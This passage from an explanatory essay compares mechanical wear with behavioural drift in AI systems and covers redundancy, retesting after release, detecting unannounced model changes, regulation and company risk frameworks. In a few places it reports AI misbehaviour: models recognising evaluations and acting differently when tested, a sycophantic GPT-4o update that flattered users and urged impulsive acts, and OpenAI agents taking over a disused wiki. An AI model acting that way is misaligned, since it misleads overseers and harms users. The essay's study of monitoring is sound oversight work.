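| Onset | Usually gradual, though a worn part can break suddenly | Often immediate, when someone changes a version, instruction or server, but sometimes gradual over a conversation or several versions |
| Direction | Almost always for the worse | Better, worse, or better on some tasks and worse on others |
| Visibility | A gauge can often measure it, but a standby device can hide it | Normal variation between answers can hide it, and a wrong answer can read as well as a right one |
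| Reversibility | The lost material does not return | Often reversible if the old version and settings still exist |
| Spread across units | Parts age at different rates | Every copy can change at once, or only one conversation or group of servers |
| Remedy | Lubricate, repair or replace the part | Find the change, then undo it or retrain the model |

The difference in onset affects when to test. It makes sense to schedule jackscrew inspections by running hours, but running hours would not have predicted any of the changes to Claude Code, which took effect when Anthropic released them. A model also does not wear out with use. Its calendar age can still matter, because the world changes after training ends and more of the model's answers become outdated.

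A change that improves an AI system's performance can also be dangerous. Suppose a new version solves more of a factory's scheduling problems but asks for human approval less often. Managers will see the better schedules, but may not notice that they are approving fewer decisions until a decision goes wrong. Wear never makes a nut work better in any respect, so a mechanic has no similar improvement to distract them from the damage.

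Changes to an AI system can be reversed quickly, whereas a mechanic cannot put metal back on a worn thread. Anthropic withdrew the instruction about short text after four days. But a company can restore an earlier version only if it has kept it, and doing so loses the newer version's improvements. GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins was in its weights, so OpenAI could not simply switch it off. Instead, it added an instruction not to mention them in Codex, its programming tool. Restoring a system also does not undo the effects of wrong answers that people have already acted on.

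The clearest practical difference is that replacing a rusty relief valve solves the problem, while a fresh copy of the same model, with the same instructions and on the same servers, will behave exactly as the old copy did.

### Two independent devices and two copies of one model

Organisations often guard against the failure of a device by installing a second one. If each device fails 1 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail at once only 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). A factory might hope for the same benefit from having a second copy of its model check how the first copy sorted maintenance reports.

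Suppose instead that the second copy fails in 95 of every 100 cases in which the first one fails. Both then fail together 0.95 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.95), which is 95 times as often as two independent devices would and hardly better than one copy alone.

How much two copies overlap depends on why they fail. Let q be the probability that the model fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of q over all inputs. If the two copies pick their answers at random separately, both fail on that input with probability q². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is:

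average of q² = p² + variance of q

The independent result, p², is correct only if every input is equally difficult. The more the failures concentrate on a few difficult inputs, the larger the variance and the less the second copy helps:

| Where the failures occur | One copy fails | Both copies fail |
|---|---|---|
| On every input, 1% of the time | 1% | 0.01% |
| On a tenth of inputs, 10% of the time | 1% | 0.1% |
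| On 2% of inputs, half the time | 1% | 0.5% |
| On 1% of inputs, every time | 1% | 1% |

A second copy of the factory's model is a useful check if the first fails because it occasionally picks an unlucky word. But if the first misreads every report about one type of valve, the second will too. Consistent errors like this are more worrying because they keep recurring on the same hazard.

Running the copies on different servers protects against some serving faults. In the 2025 episode, incorrect routing affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests overall in the worst hour, but at most 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. Using separate servers does not protect against a fault in weights that both copies share.

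Using two different models should help more, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, apparently because the same cases were hard for all the programmers. Models from different companies may share errors for the same reason, especially if the companies trained them on much the same text. The factory can find out whether they do only by giving both models the same difficult reports and counting how often they fail together.

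The same issue affects organisations with many sites. If 500 factories each have a relief valve that is stuck 1 percent of the time, about five valves will be stuck on an average day. If all 500 factories use the same AI model, and a supplier introduces a type of alarm message that the model misreads, every factory can make the same mistake in the same week. The long-run average failure rate may be no higher than for the valves, but 500 accidents in one week would overwhelm emergency services that could handle five.

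### Ageing software, worn chips and bad batches

The software engineer David Parnas argued in his 1994 paper "Software Aging" that programs age, even though their text doesn't decay any more than a correct mathematical proof does. A program becomes outdated if its owners don't adapt it to new needs, and it becomes fragile if people who don't understand its design keep changing it.

Both of these happen to AI systems. The first closely resembles concept drift. The removal of Anthropic's old workaround is arguably an example of the second, since the engineers did not know everything the workaround was doing. Neither process damages the stored program, so Parnas's paper supports the distinction between wear and behavioural drift. It also shows why a manager who sees only that old software causes more trouble might reasonably, but wrongly, treat it like old machinery.

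Engineers now also use "software ageing" for errors that build up while a program runs. These are harder to distinguish from wear, because use does cause them. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office found that a small error in the system's timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second after more than 100 hours of continuous operation, so the battery was looking for the missile in the wrong place. The Army had warned crews about very long running times without saying how long was too long, and the corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

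The Patriot's error grew with running time, as wear does, but a restart would have cleared it completely. Similarly, a fresh session with the original instructions should restore an agent whose context has pulled it away from its goal. If the agent has saved notes, the operator has to check those too, because reloading them may bring the problem back.

Computer chips do wear, and a worn chip can change what an AI system does. In 2021 Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google described processor cores that sometimes produced wrong results without reporting any error. They found a few such cores per several thousand machines, and some went wrong only after long service. A model running on a faulty core could give wrong answers even though a checksum showed that its stored weights were intact. This is both wear and behavioural drift, which by definition can have any cause. The remedy is to replace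 the chip, and retraining the model would waste money. An engineer who assumed that software never wears might not think to test the hardware.

The last hard case is a bad batch of physical parts. Suppose a supplier makes 200 relief valves with springs from the same faulty steel, and all the springs crack in the first very cold week. The valves fail as suddenly and as widely as 200 copies of a faulty model might, so simultaneous failure is not unique to AI systems. Strictly speaking, the springs failed from a manufacturing defect, not wear.

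Valves, even from the same batch, usually differ a little in their metal and surroundings, so some will probably last longer than others. Two copies of a model have identical weights, so any fault in those weights is in both from the start. Correcting the fault can also be much faster with a model. The factory might wait twelve weeks for a good valve, while a developer with a sound earlier version could restore it everywhere the same day. A developer can also release a faulty version to every customer in one afternoon.

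## Testing an AI system again after release

Operators of ordinary software watch for crashes, slow responses and error messages. This monitoring won't reveal that a language model has begun to give worse answers, because the answers still arrive promptly and without error messages. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that operators take anywhere from 24 hours to weeks to detect a silent change in a model. To notice sooner, someone has to keep testing the answers after release and be able to tell a real change from the normal variation between answers.

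### Recording the system and choosing the prompts

A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. The tester therefore records the exact model version, the standing instructions, the tools and data sources, any filters on inputs and outputs, and settings such as the amount of randomness. If a later result differs, the tester can check this record to see what else has changed.

A product name is not enough to identify the version of an AI system. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give the example of "deepseek-chat". The Chinese company DeepSeek kept that name for nineteen months while changing the system behind it across ten documented releases. All nine providers in the paper's sample also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, which are safer for customers who want stability, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was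 the one in the provider's published safety tests. The hosting company Replicate does better by labelling each version with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that they are still using exactly the version they tested.

The tester also needs a reference set of prompts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set, so that results for different versions are comparable, and on a set of fresh prompts, to reveal problems with new kinds of input. The factory that sorts maintenance reports with a model might use 2,000 old reports whose urgency its engineers have agreed on as the fixed set, and a few hundred from the past month as the fresh one.

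*RADE* measures drift between two versions as the probability that they produce different outcomes for the same prompt:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

Suppose the old and new versions each sort a different 2 percent of the factory's reports wrongly. Both versions are 98 percent accurate, but D is 4 percent, so the engineers have 80 reports to inspect. D does not count changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, a model may still answer a question about a valve but now give the wrong pressure.

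Testers should also record results separately for each category of risk. If 5 percent of the reports concern toxic gas, and accuracy on those falls from 98 to 78 percent, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions remained stable while tasks with structured data drifted more.

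In the same trial, a database function passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The paper takes this as a sign of an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure. That is possible, but a single failure could also be normal variation.

### How many prompts a test needs

The tester runs the reference set several times on the same version to measure normal variation. Results still vary somewhat with deliberate randomness switched off, because the server processes the tester's requests together with other users' requests, which slightly affect the calculation.

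Ignoring random variation in test results leads to frequent false alarms. *PRISM* (2026), a system for maintaining business chatbots, reruns its whole test suite every day and treats any new failure as drift. It then drafts a change to the chatbot's instructions for the operator to review. This can detect a real change within a day. But if a suite has 200 tests, and each independently fails at random 1 percent of the time, about 87 percent of daily runs will contain a failure even though nothing has changed.

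The tester can instead calculate how many prompts would separate a real change from chance. Let p₁ be the old rate of harmful answers and p₂ the new one. At 5 percent significance, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. At 80 percent power, it detects the change four times in five. The number of prompts for each version is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

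| Rise in harmful answers | Prompts per version | Extra harmful answers a day at 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 100,000 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 1,000 |

At 10 million queries a day, a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 0.1 to 0.2 percent means 10,000 more harmful answers daily. A developer that tested only 500 prompts per version would have about a one in four chance of detecting even a rise from 1 to 2 percent.

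The formula applies only to independent prompts. Suppose a tester words each of 230 questions ten ways, giving 2,300 prompts. If the correlation between results for the same question is 0.5, the set is only as informative as about 420 independent prompts.

Keeping good records reduces the number of prompts needed to test a new version. If many earlier tests have established the old rate precisely, about 980 prompts are enough to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent. Giving both versions the same prompts can also reduce the number. In the best case, where every prompt that caused harm before still does, about 800 are enough.

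### Alarm limits and responses

A weekly test at 5 percent significance would produce between two and three false alarms a year, and staff would probably learn to ignore them. Testing 20 categories separately at that level gives a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm each time.

A higher alarm threshold solves much of this. Suppose a developer knows that 1 percent of a system's answers to its test prompts are harmful. In a test of 2,300 prompts, it expects 23 harmful answers, with a standard deviation of √(2,300 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.8. If it sets the threshold at 38, roughly three standard deviations above 23, an unchanged system will trigger the alarm about once in 400 tests, or once in eight years of weekly testing. If the true rate doubles, a test will still trigger the alarm about nine times in ten.

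The developer should decide what to do about each result before it sees any. Otherwise a manager with a product to sell can always find a reason why this particular alarm doesn't count. A simple plan might be:

| Harmful answers in 2,300 prompts | Response |
|---|---|
| 32 or fewer | Keep the system running. |
| 33 to 37 | Test another 2,300 prompts within a day. |
| 38 or more | Restore the last version that passed. |
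| Any answer that could directly cause a death | Block that type of request at once, whatever the total. |

Customers can lose access to the old version. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon's service listed it until September. A customer that can't be sure of getting the old version back needs another option, such as having a person approve each answer.

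How often to test depends on how much harm can happen between tests. In the example with 10,000 extra harmful answers a day, a weekly test with 80 percent power would take 5.25 days on average to detect the rise, if each test uses new prompts. By then the system would have given about 52,500 extra harmful answers. A daily test would reduce this to about 7,500. Each test's 23,500 prompts would add only about 0.2 percent to the day's traffic, but grading the answers at one minute each would take a person nearly 400 hours.

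The developer should also test after every change. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a change should create a duty to outsiders. Under these rules, a provider would log and disclose any change to components such as instructions, filters or tools, update its documentation if behaviour drifted past a set limit, and repeat the full safety evaluation if the model gained a dangerous ability or began refusing significantly more or fewer requests. For internal testing, merely logging a new instruction seems too lenient, given the harm one short instruction did to Claude Code.

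Human reviewers should read a random sample of real conversations, because users will do things that no test set includes. If they find no harm in 3,000 conversations, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 0.1 percent. Reading them takes 100 hours at two minutes per conversation.

### Noticing a change that nobody announced

A customer can't test a model after every change if the provider doesn't announce its changes. Researchers have therefore developed cheap tests that detect whether a model has changed at all.

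Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the same model. They asked both to continue 25 short texts, ten times each on average, and counted how often two continuations matched at the same position. If continuations from the same source match more often than those from different sources, the two models probably differ. In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent.

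They then tested 31 *endpoints*, meaning particular models as served by particular companies, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. At the 1 percent significance level they used, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average in 31 tests.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, for smaller models, the method's power to detect compression stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, hardly better than guessing. It also found that two copies of the same model could look quite different if they ran on different serving software. A detected difference in answers therefore doesn't prove that the provider substituted another model.

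Later methods are far cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a model only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely first words of its reply. Even a slight change to the model's weights tends to shift these probabilities. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned probabilities.

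*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The method uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible first words of the reply are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model alternates between the two words, but a tiny change to its weights can make it produce the same one every time.

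They compared methods by AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different sets of models, so they are not exactly comparable:

| Method | Comparison | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
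| Log-probability tracking | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing, with randomness off | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

A cheap test that uses border inputs needs several prompts. If an unchanged model picks each of two tied words half the time, three requests will all return the same word with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. A tester with a single prompt would often mistake this for a change. With five independent prompts, the chance that this happens on all of them at once is about one in 1,000. The researchers used five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

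They found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of them is confirmed in the public change log of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. In the 2025 study, log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two providers that the researchers contacted declined to give details, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed.

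A dishonest provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts 5 percent of them, a monitor that makes 15 requests a day will miss the cheaper model on 46 percent of days. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers this kind of evasion. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. This helps distinguish partial substitution from an honest change of settings, which tends to shift all the answers a little.

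*AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by which tools it chooses, and detected a substitution in all 630 pairs of models. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider a meaningful amount of money, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. With so few checks, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent (the 95 percent upper bound), which is high if an alarm leads to an accusation of fraud.

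None of these tests shows whether a change is dangerous, but a customer could run a cheap one every hour and start the full safety test when it indicates a change. The customer should read the contract first, because six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking or have broader bans on competitive use that might cover it.

### What repeated tests miss

The reference set becomes less useful with time. Its questions may no longer resemble what users ask, and they may leak into a model's training data. A developer that adjusts its model until it passes the same 2,300 prompts can also make it safe on those prompts but little safer elsewhere. If a new version scores 99 percent on the old set and 94 percent on equally difficult fresh prompts, the tester should suspect one of these problems. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified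 outsiders keep some secret, though they don't expect either measure to fully solve the problem.

Because people can't grade thousands of answers a day, developers often use a second model as the grader, and that model can change too. Suppose 1 percent of answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful answers is then about 2.9 percent. If an update makes the grader wrongly flag 3 percent, the measured rate rises to about 3.9 percent, although the tested system hasn't changed. An update that makes the grader flag fewer answers could hide a real increase in harm. Testers can guard against this by keeping the same version of the grader and regularly checking it on answers that people have already graded.

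A model that recognises a test is harder to evaluate. Rao and colleagues note in their NIST report that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in normal use. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of test prompts and gives no harmful answers to those, but gives harmful answers to 5 percent of all other prompts. The test will show a rate of 1 percent when the true rate in use is 5 percent. A larger test won't help, because it will only estimate the wrong rate more precisely.

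The tester can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests with personal details removed, and can compare test results with a sample of actual conversations. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but does not prove that the system recognised the test, since real users may ask harder questions. Providers can also deliberately handle recognisable tests differently. A company that noticed a customer sending the letter "x" every hour could send those requests to the old model and everything else to a new one.

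### Measurement problems without an agreed solution

Rao and colleagues based their report on three workshops and 87 papers. It collects practitioners' views, so it shows what they find difficult but not how often monitoring fails.

It is hard to find out which of the model's answers were right. At the factory, a report that the model wrongly marked as routine may look correct until a pump fails three months later. If engineers investigate only the reports marked urgent, they will find every false alarm but hardly any missed dangers. They can correct this by also investigating a random sample of the reports marked routine, but this is expensive because most of those reports really are routine.

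Practitioners also have no agreed way to set baselines or decide how large a deviation should trigger action. Comparing each week with the last can miss a slow change, much as approving each extension separately hid the total growth in Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals. If the rate of harmful answers grows by 2 percent of its value every week, it will be 2.8 times as high after a year. Testers therefore need a fixed baseline from the original safety case as well as a recent one.

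Some harms can't be seen in any single conversation. A model that rates one group's job applications slightly lower may give a plausible reason every time, and the pattern appears only across thousands of applications. User complaints are a poor substitute for measurement. One workshop participant expected feedback forms to attract mainly unhappy users. Reading conversations gives better information but exposes private details, and removing those details can remove context the reviewer needs.

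The workshops did not settle how often to retest, how to divide the work between people and automated graders, or who is responsible for monitoring when one company builds a model and another deploys it.

### European and American review duties

Laws on industrial plants often set a maximum number of years between reviews, but a provider may change an AI system several times in a month. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and the US rules for AI medical devices therefore focus more on changes to the system than on the time between reviews.

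The European code is voluntary. Providers can choose another way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

The code sets out a cycle of reviews for models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers carry out lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points and a full risk assessment before release. They then monitor the model on the market and repeat the full assessment before updating the *Model Report*, in which they explain to regulators why the risks are acceptable. A developer must update this report if it has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, and normally at least every six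 months for its most capable models. Like a good accepted-risk record, the code combines a trigger with a deadline.

The triggers for retesting leave much to judgement. Abraham and Bucknall object that European rules rely on terms such as "material" change without clearly defining them. A developer unsure whether a new instruction is a material change has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer settle this question in advance with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the wording reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with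 the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr notes.

For example, the maker of a program that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it every year on new scans from adults. The plan could require each version to find at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a test set that the developers never see. A version for children would need a separate review.

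| | EU code for general-purpose models | US plan for AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The serious risks of a model with many uses | Specified changes to one device |
| When a new review is due | When the grounds for accepting the risk weaken, and normally every six months for the most capable models | When a change falls outside the plan |
| Who decides whether a change is covered | Mainly the developer, as changes arise | The manufacturer and the FDA, largely in advance |
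| Main weakness | Vague triggers | Changes that nobody planned |

The American approach makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. It suits a device with one purpose and a measurable right answer. Nobody could list every change to a general-purpose model's behaviour in advance, so the European code has to rely more on later judgement. Its signatories could still use part of the American method by setting the tests and pass marks for each routine type of update before building it.

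An American plan covers only changes that the manufacturer intends. If the brain-scan program relied on another company's model, and that company replaced the model without saying so, the manufacturer would have to detect the change on its own.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A conventional safety case describes a system at one time. A *dynamic* safety case ties each claim to an indicator that people or software keep measuring, with a limit beyond which the claim no longer has enough support. For the factory's model, part of it might look like this, with invented figures:

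| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely marks an urgent report as routine. | Errors in 300 routine reports that an engineer rereads each week | More than 5 | Engineers read every report. |
| The reports resemble those in the original test. | Share of handwritten reports | 20% | Test the model on more handwritten reports. |
| The factory is using the model it tested. | Daily check for a changed model | A change that lasts two days | Repeat the full test. |
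| Supervisors catch the model's mistakes. | Share of deliberately planted errors that they notice | Below 90% | Add a second reader. |

If the share of handwritten reports rises to 60 percent, the second claim fails, even if no accident has happened. The factory can then see which other parts of the argument depended on that claim.

Retesting a system that changes often takes a lot of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that operators would have to collect and verify evidence continuously and record which version of the system it came from. They could end up with more data than they can handle, and they lack common standards and reliable tools for revising the safety argument automatically. A company with hundreds of claims about a model it updates every week could not manage them in a spreadsheet, as a factory could with four indicators.

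Standard drift measures can also be far too insensitive. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) lists the Population Stability Index among the usual tools for monitoring language models. For each type of outcome, the index multiplies the change in its share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old shares, and adds the results. Many users treat a value below 0.1 as stable. If harmful answers rise from 1 to 2 percent of all answers, the index is only about 0.007, so an alert set at 0.1 would not flag the doubling.

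An indicator also has to fail safely. If the program that counts errors stops working, the display may keep showing last week's good result, so missing data should count as a crossed limit. Someone with authority over the whole safety case should approve any change to a limit. If a factory responds to seven errors by raising the limit from five to eight without new evidence that eight errors are safe, it repeats NASA's mistake with the Shuttle's seals.

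## How AI companies accept known risks

Repeated tests can show an AI developer how often its model gives harmful answers, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for making such decisions about the most severe risks. All three frameworks leave the final decision to the company.

### What the frameworks put on record

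The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

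OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to meet new legal requirements, explains how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The severe harms it describes include a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The worst category on the US military's scale includes a single death or a $10 million loss, but the military uses that scale for every hazard, not only for extreme ones as OpenAI's framework does.

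A safety engineer would approve of some of OpenAI's practices. The company treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. Those conditions could serve as triggers for reopening the decision, like the ones for the factory's relief valve.

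The thresholds are less useful for judging risk because they describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for every category except manipulation, but its framework does not say what probability would be too high. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Someone who had read only the framework could not tell whether the company had applied the same standard to two models.

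OpenAI's acceptance of a risk has no expiry date. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI uses the EU code's trigger and six-monthly check to decide when to update its report on a model. It can skip a six-monthly update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

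The first exception does not cover other ways an acceptance can become outdated. The factory's tank becomes more dangerous when its relief valve rusts shut, even though the tank itself is no weaker. In the same way, a model with unchanged abilities becomes more dangerous if attackers learn to get round its filters. The second exception depends on a planned release, which OpenAI may postpone. The old report could then stay in place until the next six-monthly check, unless something else triggers an update.

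Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports, in which it describes the risks from its models and its reasons for going ahead. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, internal councils review the response plan. A safety case must pass review before the company releases a model with the most dangerous abilities.

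| | Safety engineer's record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One named official, with the consent of someone who represents the people exposed | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with some cases going to the board and a trust | Internal councils |
| Basis | Severity and likelihood of harm | Capability tiers, then a judgement about the remaining risk | The company's argument in a Risk Report | Capability levels, then a safety case |
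| When it ends | On a fixed date or a trigger | No fixed date, but triggers and a six-monthly check | No fixed date, but a new Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed date, but reviewers can reopen the safety case |
| Outside check | An independent reviewer who can escalate a disagreement | Optional | Required in some circumstances | Optional |

None of the three companies has an equivalent of the military's user representative or NASA's spokespersons for astronauts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, comes closest, but it does not consent to individual releases on the public's behalf.

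Outside checks are also weak. OpenAI's framework says the company "may" ask external experts for advice, so its wording would allow a release without such advice. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that a US government centre test the most capable models, but a passage quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, limits the centre to recommending safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI's later proposal for international standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory pre-release reviews either.

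OpenAI's governance framework applies mainly to models it has released, and only in some cases to internal use. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside AI companies have often run without safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan also suspects the tests companies publish before a release do not represent how the models have been used. A company that accepted a risk based on such tests would be accepting a different risk from the one it is taking.

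### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most chatbot updates raise no concern about mass casualties, and companies approve them on more ordinary evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

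OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Alaska Airlines made a similar mistake when it extended its maintenance intervals one at a time.

Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few people's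 impressions, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well.

Those responses were poor evidence on this point. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating that it used in the trial, so the trial shared the training's weakness and was not an independent check. Suppose that 99 conversations in 100 are harmless, and in the other someone is about to make a reckless decision. A flattering update raises approval in the 99 from 80 to 84 percent. In the remaining conversation, the updated model tells the person to go ahead, and he approves of that too. The overall rating rises, and a trial with a hundred times as many users would only measure the rise more precisely.

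The testers had a weaker case than Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch, because the testers had not identified a specific danger. OpenAI could not reasonably cancel every update that a tester finds odd. But it expected this update to be fairly subtle, so delaying it by a week would probably have done little harm. Staff could have used the time to ask the testers what felt wrong and to write a test for it.

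OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode shows how easily a company can give good numbers more weight than a vague warning, but it is weak evidence of normalization because OpenAI reversed its decision within days, whereas NASA tolerated foam losses for twenty years.

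Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned trials with volunteers before some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. The promise to let testers' impressions block a release is probably the most important, because it could have changed the April decision.

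In its account, OpenAI does not name anyone who accepted the risk or mention any predefined condition for withdrawing the update. A short record could have included both. For example, a named manager might have accepted the untested risk of sycophancy for two weeks, on condition that staff read 500 conversations about personal problems on the first day and restored the old version if more than five contained bad advice.

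Some evidence suggests that safety problems can now stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This doesn't show how much influence testers' impressions now have.

### Four mechanisms behind three accidents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are predisposed to drift towards failure even when their staff are competent and well-intentioned. Its evidence comes from Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. It identifies four mechanisms in these cases and argues that all four now operate at AI companies.

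*Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, and eventually the people who urge caution have to prove there is a danger. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a similar complaint about a new OpenAI post, which he said favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

AI companies sometimes accept delays. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. But an organisation that stops for one hazard may still underestimate another. NASA grounded its whole fleet in 2002 for problems it considered dangerous, but kept flying despite foam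 loss.

*False assurance from prior success* is the belief that a model must be safe because it passed its tests and nothing went wrong after release. The company then approaches the next, more capable model with less concern.

*Structural secrecy* occurs when dividing an organisation's work among teams is enough to keep information from the people who could act on it. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who have publicly resigned from AI companies. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a more direct example. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these were not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July.

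In another episode, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it. The company later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The episode shows how familiarity can make an anomaly seem unimportant. NASA's managers used the label "in family" similarly.

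*Erosion of independent oversight* is the best supported of the four claims, because the companies' own frameworks show that they write, apply and enforce the rules meant to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of that work for the US regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns.

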